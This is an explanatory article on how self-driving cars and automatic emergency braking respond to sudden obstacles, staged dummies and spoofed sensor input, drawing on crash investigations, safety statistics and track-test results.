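# Can a Dummy in the Road Force a Self-Driving Car to Stop? Sudden Obstacles, Staged Hazards and Spoofed Signs

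## Why a self-driving car brakes hard, and what counts as a forced stop

A self-driving car is a vehicle in which sensors and software do some or all of the driving. Its most basic safety function is to brake for anything it might otherwise hit, such as a car that has stopped ahead, a child who runs out between parked vehicles, or a box that fell off a lorry. Many ordinary cars have a simpler version, automatic emergency braking (AEB), which applies the brakes when it predicts a collision. Engineers design both to act on incomplete evidence, because waiting for complete evidence would often mean braking too late.

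Other people can exploit that caution. Someone who stands a dummy in the road, projects a picture of a pedestrian onto the asphalt or feeds false signals to the sensors may be able to stop a car where nobody is in danger. A forced stop is one that someone deliberately causes by giving the car an apparent reason to brake. A false stop is braking for something that is absent or harmless, whether or not anyone intended it. Sign spoofing is a related attack that makes a car miss a real road sign, or detect one that has no authority or does not exist.

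### From the sensors to the brakes

When a pedestrian steps off the kerb in front of a robotaxi, a driverless car that carries passengers for hire, the car's cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses) each register her differently. Perception, the software that turns sensor data into a list of objects with positions and speeds, merges these readings into a single entry, such as a person-sized object a certain distance ahead, moving left at walking pace. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*, an article about hard braking that hurt test drivers, reports that software in the two American companies' vehicles then tracks each object, assesses whether it poses a collision risk, and calculates how hard to brake or whether to steer clear instead, taking into account speed, road surface and grip.

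A self-driving car has to track an object over several camera frames to measure its speed, because a single frame gives only its position. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (Hiratsuka, Takada and Kawano, 2026) describes an emergency brake that estimates closing speed by fitting a line through the last second of distance measurements. It needs at least six measurements and takes ten a second, so about half a second passes before it can estimate a new object's speed. Losing track of an object can delay braking for the same reason. In the simulations of *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), a car on a highway lost sight of the vehicle ahead for more than 0.4 s. When that vehicle reappeared, the controller treated it as newly detected, braking began 0.6 s late on average, and 27.3 percent of the runs ended in a collision.

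The next step is to predict whether a collision will occur. For two vehicles, *Optimal Alarms for Vehicular Collision Detection* (Motro, Ghosh and Bhat, 2017) frames this as finding the probability that their outlines will overlap before a cutoff time, given their current positions and a model of how they move. One robust method is to draw many possible futures at random and count the share in which the vehicles touch.

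Planning software decides whether the car continues, slows, stops or changes lane. *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) divides planning into route planning, which picks the roads; behavioural planning, which decides whether to go or stop; and local planning, which turns that decision into an exact path and speed. The control system then sends an electronic command to the brakes, and the anti-lock and stability systems keep the car from skidding.

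Some newer designs replace most of this chain with one learned model. Hiratsuka and colleagues trained a model that takes two camera frames, the car's recent motion and a point on its route, and directly outputs 2.5 seconds of planned acceleration and steering. It did not brake reliably. In 64 percent of its front collisions in simulation, the final plan included no deceleration. The team therefore added a separate rule-based emergency brake that can only slow the car down.

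### AEB, driver assistance and driverless cars

*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering body SAE International, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). A Level 1 system handles either steering or speed, and a Level 2 system handles both. A human driver must supervise at either level. Both are commonly called driver assistance, though SAE uses that name only for Level 1. A Level 3 car drives itself but may prompt a human to take over. A Level 4 car drives itself within set conditions, with no human ready to step in, and this is what "driverless car" means here. PAVE's educational handout *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives a local driverless taxi as an example. Level 5 removes the conditions, and nobody sells such a car.

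SAE does not classify AEB as driving automation because it intervenes only for a moment and leaves the driver's role unchanged. From Level 3 upwards, the driving system's functions include avoiding crashes.

AEB brakes only when a crash is close, and it backs up a driver who should already be braking. *Vision Zero* (2019) explains that manufacturers tuned the AEB of its day to make very few false stops, and accepted more misses in return, because an abrupt last-second stop frightens the driver and invites a collision from behind. A car with AEB driving straight through a mannequin is therefore weak evidence about a robotaxi, which can see the same figure from farther off, slow early or change lane, and which has no driver to catch its mistakes. Evidence from robotaxis transfers just as badly to assisted cars. A driver who sees that the "pedestrian" is a shop dummy can overrule the system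 and carry on, while a robotaxi's software has to decide what to do or call for help.

### Stopping distance

Physics settles part of the question before any software does. A car that travels at speed v, reacts after a delay t and then brakes at a constant deceleration a needs a distance of

d = vt + v²/(2a)

to stop. The term vt is the ground it covers before the brakes bite, and v²/(2a) is the braking itself. At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), with a delay of 0.5 s, the car covers about 7 m before it starts to slow. Hard braking at 7 m/s² takes another 14 m, for a total of about 21 m. A gentle stop at 3 m/s², which passengers would barely remark on, takes about 39 m in all.

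The same object can therefore lead to three outcomes, depending on how far away it is when it appears in the car's path. If it appears less than 21 m away, the car will hit it despite braking, unless it can swerve. Between 21 and 39 m, the car has to brake hard to avoid it. Beyond 39 m, the car can stop normally or steer around it. An object "appears" when the software detects it in the path and can react, which may be well after a human eye could have seen it.

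Making a car stop is different from making it brake hard. A dummy in plain view on a long straight road may well stop a robotaxi, but a system that works properly will stop gently. It will brake hard only if an obstacle appears with little warning, and with slightly less warning the car will hit the obstacle.

Braking helps even when an obstacle appears closer than 21 m. A car that meets one at 15 m still hits it, but at about 32 km/h instead of 50. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a hard stop from 100 km/h takes about 69 m. A slippery road also lengthens stopping distances because the tyres can't slow the car as quickly.

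The emergency brake that Hiratsuka and colleagues built rearranges this formula to calculate deceleration. It subtracts a 2.5 m margin and the distance the car closes in 0.4 s from the gap to the obstacle, then calculates the deceleration that would use up exactly the remaining distance. It intervenes when that deceleration exceeds 3 m/s², and never commands more than 8 m/s². For a car approaching a stationary obstacle at 50 km/h, it starts braking at a gap of about 40 m and commands the full 8 m/s² at a gap of 20 m.

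Official stopping distances can leave out some of the distance a car travels before it brakes. In June 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, proposed new brake rules for cars without pedals. Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the measurement would begin when the driving system transmits its electronic braking command. It would therefore exclude the time taken by perception and planning before that command, which is most of t.

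### How sure the car must be

The harder problem is deciding whether there is anything to stop for. Let p be the probability that a person is in the way and that the car will hit them unless it brakes. Let H be the cost of hitting a person and F the cost of a needless stop. Driving on then costs pH on average, and braking costs (1 − p)F. Braking is the better choice when

p > F/(F + H).

Motro and colleagues derive the same rule for collision alarms in general. They suggest, as an illustration, that a missed collision might be ten times as bad as a false alarm, which puts the threshold at about 9 percent. The ratio must be far larger when a human life is at stake. If H is 1,000 times F, the car should brake whenever p exceeds about 0.1 percent.

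That threshold is so low that a car 99.8 percent sure the road is clear should still stop. Of a thousand stops right at the threshold, 999 would turn out to be needless, even though each was the right decision on the evidence. Someone can therefore force a stop with an unconvincing imitation of a person, as long as the software can't rule out that it is a real one.

The formula simplifies by assuming that braking prevents all harm, which is false within 21 m, and that F is fixed, although a needless stop is much more dangerous with a lorry close behind than on an empty street. Probabilities this small are also hard to estimate by drawing random futures, because if p is 0.001, most batches of 500 futures contain no collision. Working systems can balance F and H indirectly, through detection thresholds. The emergency brake in Hiratsuka and colleagues' simulations ignores any detection with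 a confidence score of 0.5 or less and anything more than 1.3 m to the side of the planned path. These thresholds affect the balance between F and H, although the confidence score is not a probability and so can't be used directly as p in the formula.

Companies have their own reasons to set H high. A needless stop usually leads only to a complaint. Wan and colleagues hypothesise that commercial planning software leans towards caution because one fatal crash can lead to lawsuits, do lasting damage to a firm's reputation and halt its business.

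Better sensors and software ease the trade-off between missing people and braking for false alarms, but they don't eliminate it. Any given detector assigns scores to what it sees, and the scores of real people overlap with those of shadows, reflections and street furniture. A person in dark clothes at dusk may score lower than a shiny bollard. If engineers lower the threshold enough to detect that person, the detector will also mistake the bollard for a person.

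*Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026) reports tests of a system in which a camera checks what the radar has reported. At the chosen threshold, the system confirmed 99.4 percent of the real obstacles, but only 66.4 percent of its confirmations were real, so about one in three was a false alarm. In the evening, when street lighting and reflective surfaces added spurious edges to the image, nearly three in four were false. Raising the threshold reduced the false alarms, but beyond a certain point, further increases lost more in missed obstacles than they gained in fewer false alarms. The tests used 317 samples and measured what the system detected, not whether a car braked.

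Software that checks the road ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour, nearly all of them with nobody in the way. If errors were independent, an error rate of one in 10,000 would still cause three or four false alarms an hour. Errors aren't independent, since the same shadow can cause them in successive frames, but engineers rarely let a single frame trigger the brakes because even a low error rate can produce frequent false alarms.

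The common remedy is to wait and see whether the object persists. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) proposes a last-resort brake that requires agreement across consecutive scans. In simulated crossings, it braked falsely in 799 of 71,497 trials without a collision, or 1.12 percent. It also braked in only 26,276 of the 34,663 collisions that braking could have avoided, missing about a quarter. This is acceptable, according to the paper, because the brake only backs up the main driving system, which should already have dealt with anything visible for longer. Without a dependable main system, that miss rate would be hard to accept. Uber's engineers had used a cruder version of this approach in the test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. Its software held back any planned emergency braking for a full second in case the alarm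 was false, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*.

Braking more readily can also get a car hit from behind more often. When Hiratsuka and colleagues added their emergency brake, the number of simulated scenes with an at-fault collision fell from 34 to 11 on average, out of 150. In the first set of runs, the number of scenes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind rose from 15 to 25. They had tuned the brake on those same 150 scenes, so the benefit is probably somewhat overstated. The rise in rear-end collisions may be overstated too, because simulated drivers may follow less attentively than real ones. Still, there is little reason to doubt the direction of either change.

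The US federal AEB rule, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, addresses the same trade-off by setting requirements for both failing to brake and braking needlessly. Cars must avoid touching the test vehicles and pedestrian mannequins in their path. They must also not add braking of 0.25 g or more (about 2.5 m/s²) when they cross a steel plate in the road, or pass between two parked cars, at 80 km/h. The false-stop test covers only those two scenes, and leaves out images, sensor interference and almost everything else that might fool a car.

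Carmakers complain that the rule pushes too far towards braking. John Bozzella, head of their Alliance for Automotive Innovation, said that without substantial changes it would make cars drive unpredictably and erratically, according to a Reuters report in Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. His group is suing to block the rule, so he is not a neutral source, but the trade-off he describes is real. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline from 2029 to 2031. It cited preliminary tests in which automatic emergency braking on 2025-model cars struggled at high speed and in low light, as CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports.

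False stops can happen without an attacker. Truck drivers have complained to regulators that automatic emergency braking (AEB) activated for an overpass's shadow or for a guardrail on a bend, according to Land Line's *NHTSA*, a report in the trucking press. NHTSA has been investigating certain Freightliner trucks since May 2023, after 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle in the road. Some of those trucks stopped completely in the travel lane.

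### Four ways to trigger a stop

Someone who wants to force a stop can target different steps in the process that leads a car to brake, and what we can conclude from a success depends on which step failed.

When a solid object is in the car's path, the sensors detect something real, perception places it correctly, and planning stops for it. This is correct behaviour even if the object is a dummy, because the car has no safe way to establish that a human shape is not a person, and hitting a solid figure can do damage in any case. Wan and colleagues excluded objects directly ahead of the car from their search for flaws in planning software because they did not consider stopping for them a flaw. Standard No. 127 requires cars to brake for mannequins, including a child-sized one that crosses from behind parked vehicles. A dummy in the road can therefore cause a forced stop that is not a false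 stop. Engineers have little to fix in this case, since software that learned to ignore realistic dummies would sooner or later ignore a person.

Braking for a phantom, an image without depth, is a fault to repair. A projector or screen shows the camera a pedestrian or a sign where there is only flat road or a flat panel, and the perception system classifies the picture as real. Lidar measures distance and should not detect a physical body where the camera does, so a car that compares its sensors has a check that a car relying on cameras alone lacks.

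False sensor data enters one step earlier, when an attacker interferes with the measurement itself. For instance, a lidar can register an attacker's laser pulses as reflections from an object. All the later software then processes the false data correctly, and the car may stop for an object that isn't there. The same kind of interference can hide a real vehicle, so the car may fail to stop. In the lidar simulations of *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, such misses degraded safety more than any other perception error.

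The last case is a harmless object beside the path. The sensors and perception software correctly detect a box off the road, but the planning software mistakenly treats it as a reason not to proceed. Wan and colleagues found that roadside objects could halt open-source driving software in this way. Such a stop is false in the full sense, and the remedy is to correct the decision rules, because a better sensor would only detect the harmless box more precisely.

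### What "reliably" means

Claims that some trick "stops self-driving cars" usually rest on one part of a longer sequence. A trigger is reliable only if the car detects it, brakes, and comes to a full stop, and if the same thing happens with other cars, at other speeds, and in other light.

A trigger that succeeds at an early stage may still fail to stop the car. If it works in 90 percent of the trials that reach each of the first three stages, it halts the car in about 73 percent of all attempts. A laboratory that measures only detection would report 90 percent. A car can also count as braking, then ease off and drive on. Under Standard No. 127, AEB braking has begun once the car slows at 0.15 g, or about 1.5 m/s², half the deceleration of the gentle stop described above.

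Most demonstrations repeat the test too few times. Ten stops in ten trials are consistent with a true stopping rate as low as 74 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, and that estimate applies only to the car and conditions tested. With the same software and threshold, the radar and camera system described above gave mostly correct confirmations by day and mostly false ones in the evening.

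## How cars have responded to real people entering the road

An Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg at about 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo SUV, was running Uber's experimental driving software, with a human operator behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. It approached at about 72 km/h (45 mph) on a dry street with working street lights. There was no crosswalk where she crossed.

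The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's logs to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was nearly 110 m away. A gentle stop from that speed takes about 75 m, so the car had enough room to stop, but it never braked hard.

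| Seconds before impact | Software's label | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, outside the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Stationary or along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
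| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Braking withheld for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Alert to the operator, plan for a gradual slowdown |

The software used the labels to predict where an object would go. It predicted that a vehicle or a bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. It assigned an unknown object no destination, treated it as stationary, and counted it as an obstacle only if it was directly in the car's path. Whenever the label changed, the software also discarded the record of where the object had been. Herzberg was walking across the road the whole time, but after each change the software had no earlier positions from which to project her sideways motion. It could have predicted a crossing away from a crosswalk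 if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

The software finally placed her in the car's path 1.2 seconds before impact, which triggered Uber's rule for emergencies. Uber defined an emergency as one that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or deceleration that built up faster than 5 m/s³. To guard against false alarms, the software then withheld the brakes for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. The NTSB found that it gave the operator no warning when this delay began. After that second, the car would brake up to its limits only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, although harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

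The discarded tracking history probably mattered more than the one-second delay. Going by the logged speeds, the car was about 22 m from Herzberg when the delay began. Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have cut the impact speed from 63 km/h to roughly 28 km/h. But Uber limited how fast braking could build up, so braking from that moment would still have led to an impact at 50 km/h or more. A car that had predicted her path two or three seconds earlier could have stopped.

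Uber relied on the operator to catch whatever the software missed, but she was looking at her phone and turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. It found that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking without fully replacing it.

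After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and to brake up to its limit even when braking can't prevent a collision. The company told the NTSB that the new version would have identified Herzberg and started controlled braking more than four seconds before impact, according to Fortune (2019). This is physically plausible, since the car was then about 76 m away, but the claim comes from Uber, whose engineers already knew the scene in detail.

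The Uber case shows that a car can detect something for more than five seconds and still not brake for it, although a 2018 prototype is a poor guide to how a current robotaxi would behave. It also shows that an object's label isn't always decisive, because Uber's rules treated a motionless object directly in the lane as an obstacle even if the software could not identify it.

### Santa Monica, January 2026

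On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., an empty Waymo robotaxi hit a 9-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, just after dropping off a passenger in front of the school. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account that draws on video from the school and the car, describes five vehicles queued at a stop sign in the oncoming lane. The girl got out of the fifth vehicle and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV ahead, a Chevrolet Suburban. The robotaxi braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

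The robotaxi had far less warning than the Uber car because the girl came out from behind the SUV. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge, then braked hard from about 17 mph (27 km/h) to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before contact.

The NTSB independently confirms only part of that account. It says the car was travelling at 17 mph and braked, but gives no speed at impact. The 6 mph figure also appears in the crash report Waymo filed with NHTSA, which Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces, but it isn't a second measurement because both figures come from Waymo.

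The two federal agencies also describe the scene differently. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the notice that opened its investigation on 28 January, the girl ran from behind a double-parked SUV, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. In the NTSB's account, the SUV was waiting in a queue. A large vehicle hid the girl in both accounts, but NHTSA's includes more visible reasons for the car to slow down before she ran out.

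The NHTSA inquiry mainly concerns whether the car should have been going more slowly. The agency is examining whether the car was appropriately cautious so close to a school at drop-off time, whether it kept to posted speed limits, and what it did after the impact. The crash happened in a 25 mph zone, about 12 m beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. At 17 mph a car covers that distance in about 1.6 seconds, so the car had only just left the slower zone. The NTSB's account doesn't establish how fast the car was going there.

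If Waymo's impact speed is right, the same car traveling at 15 mph instead of 17 would have stopped just short of the girl, provided that it began braking at the same point and braked equally hard. Braking distance depends on the square of speed, so at any given braking force, slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes more road than stopping completely from 15 mph (17² − 6² = 253, while 15² = 225).

The car's behaviour after the impact raises fewer obvious concerns. It stopped almost immediately, a remote Waymo employee in Michigan called the emergency services, and the car stayed nearby until the police arrived. Regulators have reason to check what a car does after a collision, because a robotaxi from another company, Cruise, once dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

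Santa Monica police said preliminary information placed the girl outside the crosswalk and away from the crossing guard, according to Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*. Her location is relevant to how predictable she was, but it doesn't answer NHTSA's question about caution. In early September 2026, the NTSB still listed all aspects of the crash as under investigation and had not determined a probable cause. NHTSA's opening notice contains questions but no findings.

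### The attentive human as a yardstick

In a statement quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Responds Regarding Child Hit By Robotaxi* (2026), Waymo defended the car's response by citing its peer-reviewed model. According to the model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph (23 km/h). If that is right, the car hit her at less than half the speed that driver would have.

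Waymo's usual reference driver is called NIEON ("non-impaired with eyes on the conflict"). Victor (2021), in a Waymo presentation, describes this driver as attentive and always watching the conflict, with response times fitted to data from unimpaired people who had their eyes on the road. No real driver is always this attentive, so NIEON is a demanding standard for reaction time.

To judge a response, analysts reconstruct the event, put the model driver in the car's place and calculate what would have happened. The simplest version, with braking alone, uses the same terms as the stopping-distance formula: speed v, reaction delay t and deceleration a. If a person appears at a distance D, and the driver reacts before reaching the person but can't stop in time, the impact speed is

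v(impact) = √(v² − 2a(D − vt)).

The analysts then compare that speed with what the real car did. A full model would also have to account for steering and the time braking force takes to build up.

The result is very sensitive to the assumed reaction time, t. If the Waymo car and the model driver both braked at 7 m/s² from 17 mph, braking about 0.3 seconds later would account for an impact at 14 mph instead of 6 mph. A computer could plausibly react that much sooner than a person, but t depends partly on whether timing starts when a child's head shows past a bumper or later, when the child is plainly running into the lane. Waymo reconstructed its own crash, and peer review of the model in general doesn't verify that reconstruction.

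A larger objection is that Waymo's comparison with a driver "in this same situation" seems to assume one already travelling at 17 mph when the girl appeared. A careful person driving past a school at drop-off time might have been going at 12 mph. The model can show that the car reacted well once the emergency began, but not that it drove well up to that point. The NTSB made a similar comparison in its finding about Tempe, where an attentive human would probably have avoided the collision.

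### Pedestrian injuries per mile

The largest body of data on how often driverless cars hit people comes from Waymo, which publishes its mileage and compares its crashes with those of human drivers. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They had been in 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, regardless of fault. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had about 93 such crashes over the same distance, which would make its cars' rate 93 percent lower.

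That comparison group is ordinary human drivers in the same areas, including drunk, tired and distracted ones. Waymo starts from police crash records for passenger vehicles and leaves out motorways. It raises the injury figures to account for the roughly 32 percent of injury crashes that are not reported to police, and gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most. The company says it can't produce a similar rate for attentive drivers alone, because nobody knows how many miles people drive while attentive.

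With only 7 crashes, chance plays some part in the result. If the estimate of 93 expected crashes were exact, the usual 95 percent interval for a count of 7 would run from about 3 to 14, or a reduction of 84 to 97 percent. Most of the remaining uncertainty is in the estimate of 93, which includes a correction for unreported crashes. Waymo acknowledges that putting a confidence interval on this correction isn't straightforward, and that the true share of crashes that go unreported may vary between places. Without the correction, the expected number would fall to about 63, and the reduction would still be close to 90 percent.

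*Rise of the machines*, a 2026 preprint by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, provides a partly independent check. All three work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. They read the reports that companies must file with NHTSA after crashes involving driving automation, and judged from each description whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They then compared the crashes that met this standard with police-reported crashes of human drivers.

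Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's overall crash rate was 68 percent lower than that of human drivers, with a 95 percent interval of 60 to 75 percent. The pedestrian result is inconclusive because only one Waymo pedestrian crash qualified for the comparison, against about four expected at the human rate. Waymo's rate was therefore 0.24 times the human rate, but the interval of 0.03 to 1.69 includes both a very large improvement and a rate higher than the human one. For cyclists, the ratio was 1.19, based on three crashes, with an equally wide interval.

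Across all companies, Teoh and colleagues found 39 crashes that involved a pedestrian and excluded 33 of them as too minor for a police report. This is defensible, since people also leave minor knocks unreported, but Waymo's count was only one, so judging a few of its cases differently would change it considerably. The check also isn't fully independent, because the companies supplied both the mileage and the crash descriptions.

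The two analyses also give different rates for how often human drivers hit pedestrians. Waymo's benchmark is about 0.34 injury crashes per million miles, four times the 0.08 police-reported pedestrian crashes per million miles in the IIHS data. The correction for unreported crashes explains some of this gap. Location probably explains much of the rest, since the IIHS averaged over whole urban areas while Waymo gave more weight to the busy districts where its robotaxis drive. Waymo's approach to location seems fairer, because a car meets more pedestrians in central San Francisco than in a suburb. Even at the lower IIHS rate, human drivers would have had about 23 pedestrian crashes over 271.3 million miles, against Waymo's 7. The exact percentage is uncertain, but only a much larger error would erase the difference.

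These findings don't extend to other companies, because only Waymo publishes enough mileage for such a comparison. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey restricted his conclusion that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers to "a limited scale".

### Stops that leave no crash report

A low injury rate could come from cars that recognise people well, or from cars that brake for almost anything. Crash data can't easily distinguish the two, because companies file crash reports only when there has been a crash. They file none when a robotaxi stops for a shadow on an empty street or correctly stops for a running child. The records therefore can't show what share of sudden hazards, including people who stepped out on purpose, the cars handled well.

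Some needless stops end in a collision, usually when the vehicle behind fails to stop. If robotaxis braked needlessly much more often than people do, other drivers should rear-end them more often. In the IIHS data, other drivers rear-ended robotaxis at 0.60 times the rate for human-driven cars, with an interval from 0.35 to 1.03. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front at only 0.09 times the human rate. The improvement is therefore much smaller for the kind of crash that needless braking would cause, although another driver's inattention would produce the same pattern. In Waymo's own figures, front-to-rear collisions made up nearly half of its injury crashes, with 88 against an expected 169.

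The way analysts sort crashes makes it harder to find those that began with a robotaxi's braking. When a car brakes for a pedestrian and another vehicle hits it from behind, Teoh and colleagues count a rear-end crash and no pedestrian crash. Waymo leaves out any crash in which nothing touched its vehicle, such as when a robotaxi brakes suddenly and two cars behind it collide with each other. Both choices make the data match police records more closely.

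These statistics don't identify stops for dummies, so they don't directly measure how a car would treat one. The nearest evidence is Waymo's account of the Santa Monica collision. If the car did respond as soon as the girl began to emerge, it had only a fraction of a second to assess a partly visible moving figure. Software that brakes on so little evidence would probably brake for a convincing dummy too, although a single collision, described mainly by the company involved, can't show how often.

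## Track tests and demonstrations with dummies

Track tests can show how often a car would brake for a dummy, which crash records can't. Testers drive a car towards a human-shaped target on a closed course, at a set speed and in measured light, and record whether the car brakes and whether it touches the target. Most published results concern automatic emergency braking (AEB) in ordinary cars, and they vary widely with the car, the lighting and the dummy's clothes.

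### How a test target imitates a person

Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) sets out how the European safety-rating programme tests whether new cars avoid collisions. It requires adult and child pedestrian targets that meet ISO 19206-2, part of a series of international standards that also covers car, cyclist and motorcyclist targets. A pedestrian target has to look roughly like a person to every common type of sensor and be soft enough for a car to hit without damage.

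Detection software learns from images of real people to recognise a pedestrian by outline, proportions and contrast with the background. A figure with a human shape and ordinary clothes therefore has a fair chance of being detected as a person. Shop mannequins and pictures of pedestrians projected onto the road both have the right shape.

It is harder to make a dummy that resembles a person on radar. Radar sends out radio waves and measures the echo. A human body returns a reasonably strong echo because it is mostly water, but foam and air-filled plastic let much of the signal through, so the maker of a test target has to strengthen the echo to about human level by other means. Radar also measures speed, using the difference in frequency between the outgoing wave and the echo. A walking person produces a spread of speeds, since each foot rests on the ground and then swings forward faster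 than the body. Both Euro NCAP pedestrian targets are articulated, and moving legs reproduce some of that spread. The spread is clearest when someone walks along the road, because radar measures only motion towards or away from the sensor.

Lidar detects a solid dummy's three-dimensional shape, which a projected image lacks. The strength of the reflection depends on how well the dummy's clothes reflect infrared light, and fabric that looks black may still reflect it well.

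A standard target is a much more consistent imitation than an improvised one. An improvised dummy may look realistic on camera but barely register on radar, and whether the car then brakes depends on how its software combines the two sensors' data.

### The crossings that testers stage

The Euro NCAP protocol has five scenarios in which a car moving forward meets a pedestrian. An adult walks out from the near side of the road, an adult runs across from the far side, a child runs out from behind an obstruction, an adult walks ahead of the car in the same direction, or an adult crosses a side road as the car turns into it. All but the turning scenario take place both by day and at night, according to a list from MathWorks, which sells software for simulating the tests.

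The hidden child is the closest of these to a staged sudden hazard, and it is difficult because the car has so little room to stop. If the child runs at 5 km/h and starts 2 m from the car's path, at the edge of the obstruction, she reaches the path in about 1.4 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels 20 m in that time, but needs about 21 m to stop with a half-second delay and hard braking. Even if it detected the child the instant she came into view, it would narrowly fail to stop in time.

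The protocol also defines when a car has braked. Testers find the first moment when deceleration exceeds 3 m/s², then trace back to when it first passed 1 m/s², and count that earlier moment as the start of AEB. A car that never brakes harder than 3 m/s², the deceleration of a gentle stop, doesn't count as having activated AEB. The tests therefore measure roughly the kind of braking that someone trying to force a sudden stop would want.

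### How often cars stop

*Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025), by the American motoring organisation AAA, reports tests on four cars from the 2024 and 2025 model years: a Honda Accord, a Toyota Camry, a Chevrolet Malibu and a Tesla Model 3. Each drove at 25 mph (40 km/h) towards an adult target that crossed at a right angle. At night, the cars avoided the target 60 percent of the time. In AAA's matching night test in 2019, the cars it tested that year hit the target every time.

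That is a large improvement in six years, although the figure is an average over four cars, which may have differed widely in how often they stopped. The 60 percent also counts only runs in which the car avoided contact, so a car that braked hard but still touched the target would count as a failure. The share of runs with some braking was probably higher.

AAA also dressed the target in the high-visibility clothing that American road workers and emergency crews wear. During the day, the cars still avoided it 95 percent of the time. At night, the clothing improved avoidance in some cases, but in others the system lost the target completely.

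The IIHS found the same kind of inconsistency in more detailed night tests. Its *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) describes how researchers drove three 2023 models at 25 mph towards an adult dummy crossing the track. The dummy wore black, white, a reflective jacket with black trousers, or black with reflective strips on its limbs and joints. The researchers tested with no road lighting, with 10 lux at the crosswalk and with the federally recommended 20 lux.

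The table gives the average reduction in speed with dipped headlights. A figure of 100 percent means the car stopped short of the dummy every time.

| Car | Road lighting | Black clothes | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
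| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |
| Subaru Forester | None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Subaru Forester | 10 lux | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| Subaru Forester | 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The Honda hit the dummy in 84 percent of its runs and the Mazda in 88 percent, while the Subaru hit it once. All three cars faced the same dummy at the same speed, so whether a dummy made a car with AEB stop in 2023 depended mainly on the car.

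Hit rates understate how well a dummy can force a car to slow or stop, because a car may brake hard and still hit it. When the dummy wore black at 20 lux, the Mazda lost 84 percent of its speed on average, leaving 4 mph at impact. A person in the car would have felt that as a sudden stop. The cars slowed at least somewhat on average in 28 of the 39 combinations of car, clothing and lighting, which included an extra test of black clothes with main beams. But neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed at all for the reflective strips, in any light.

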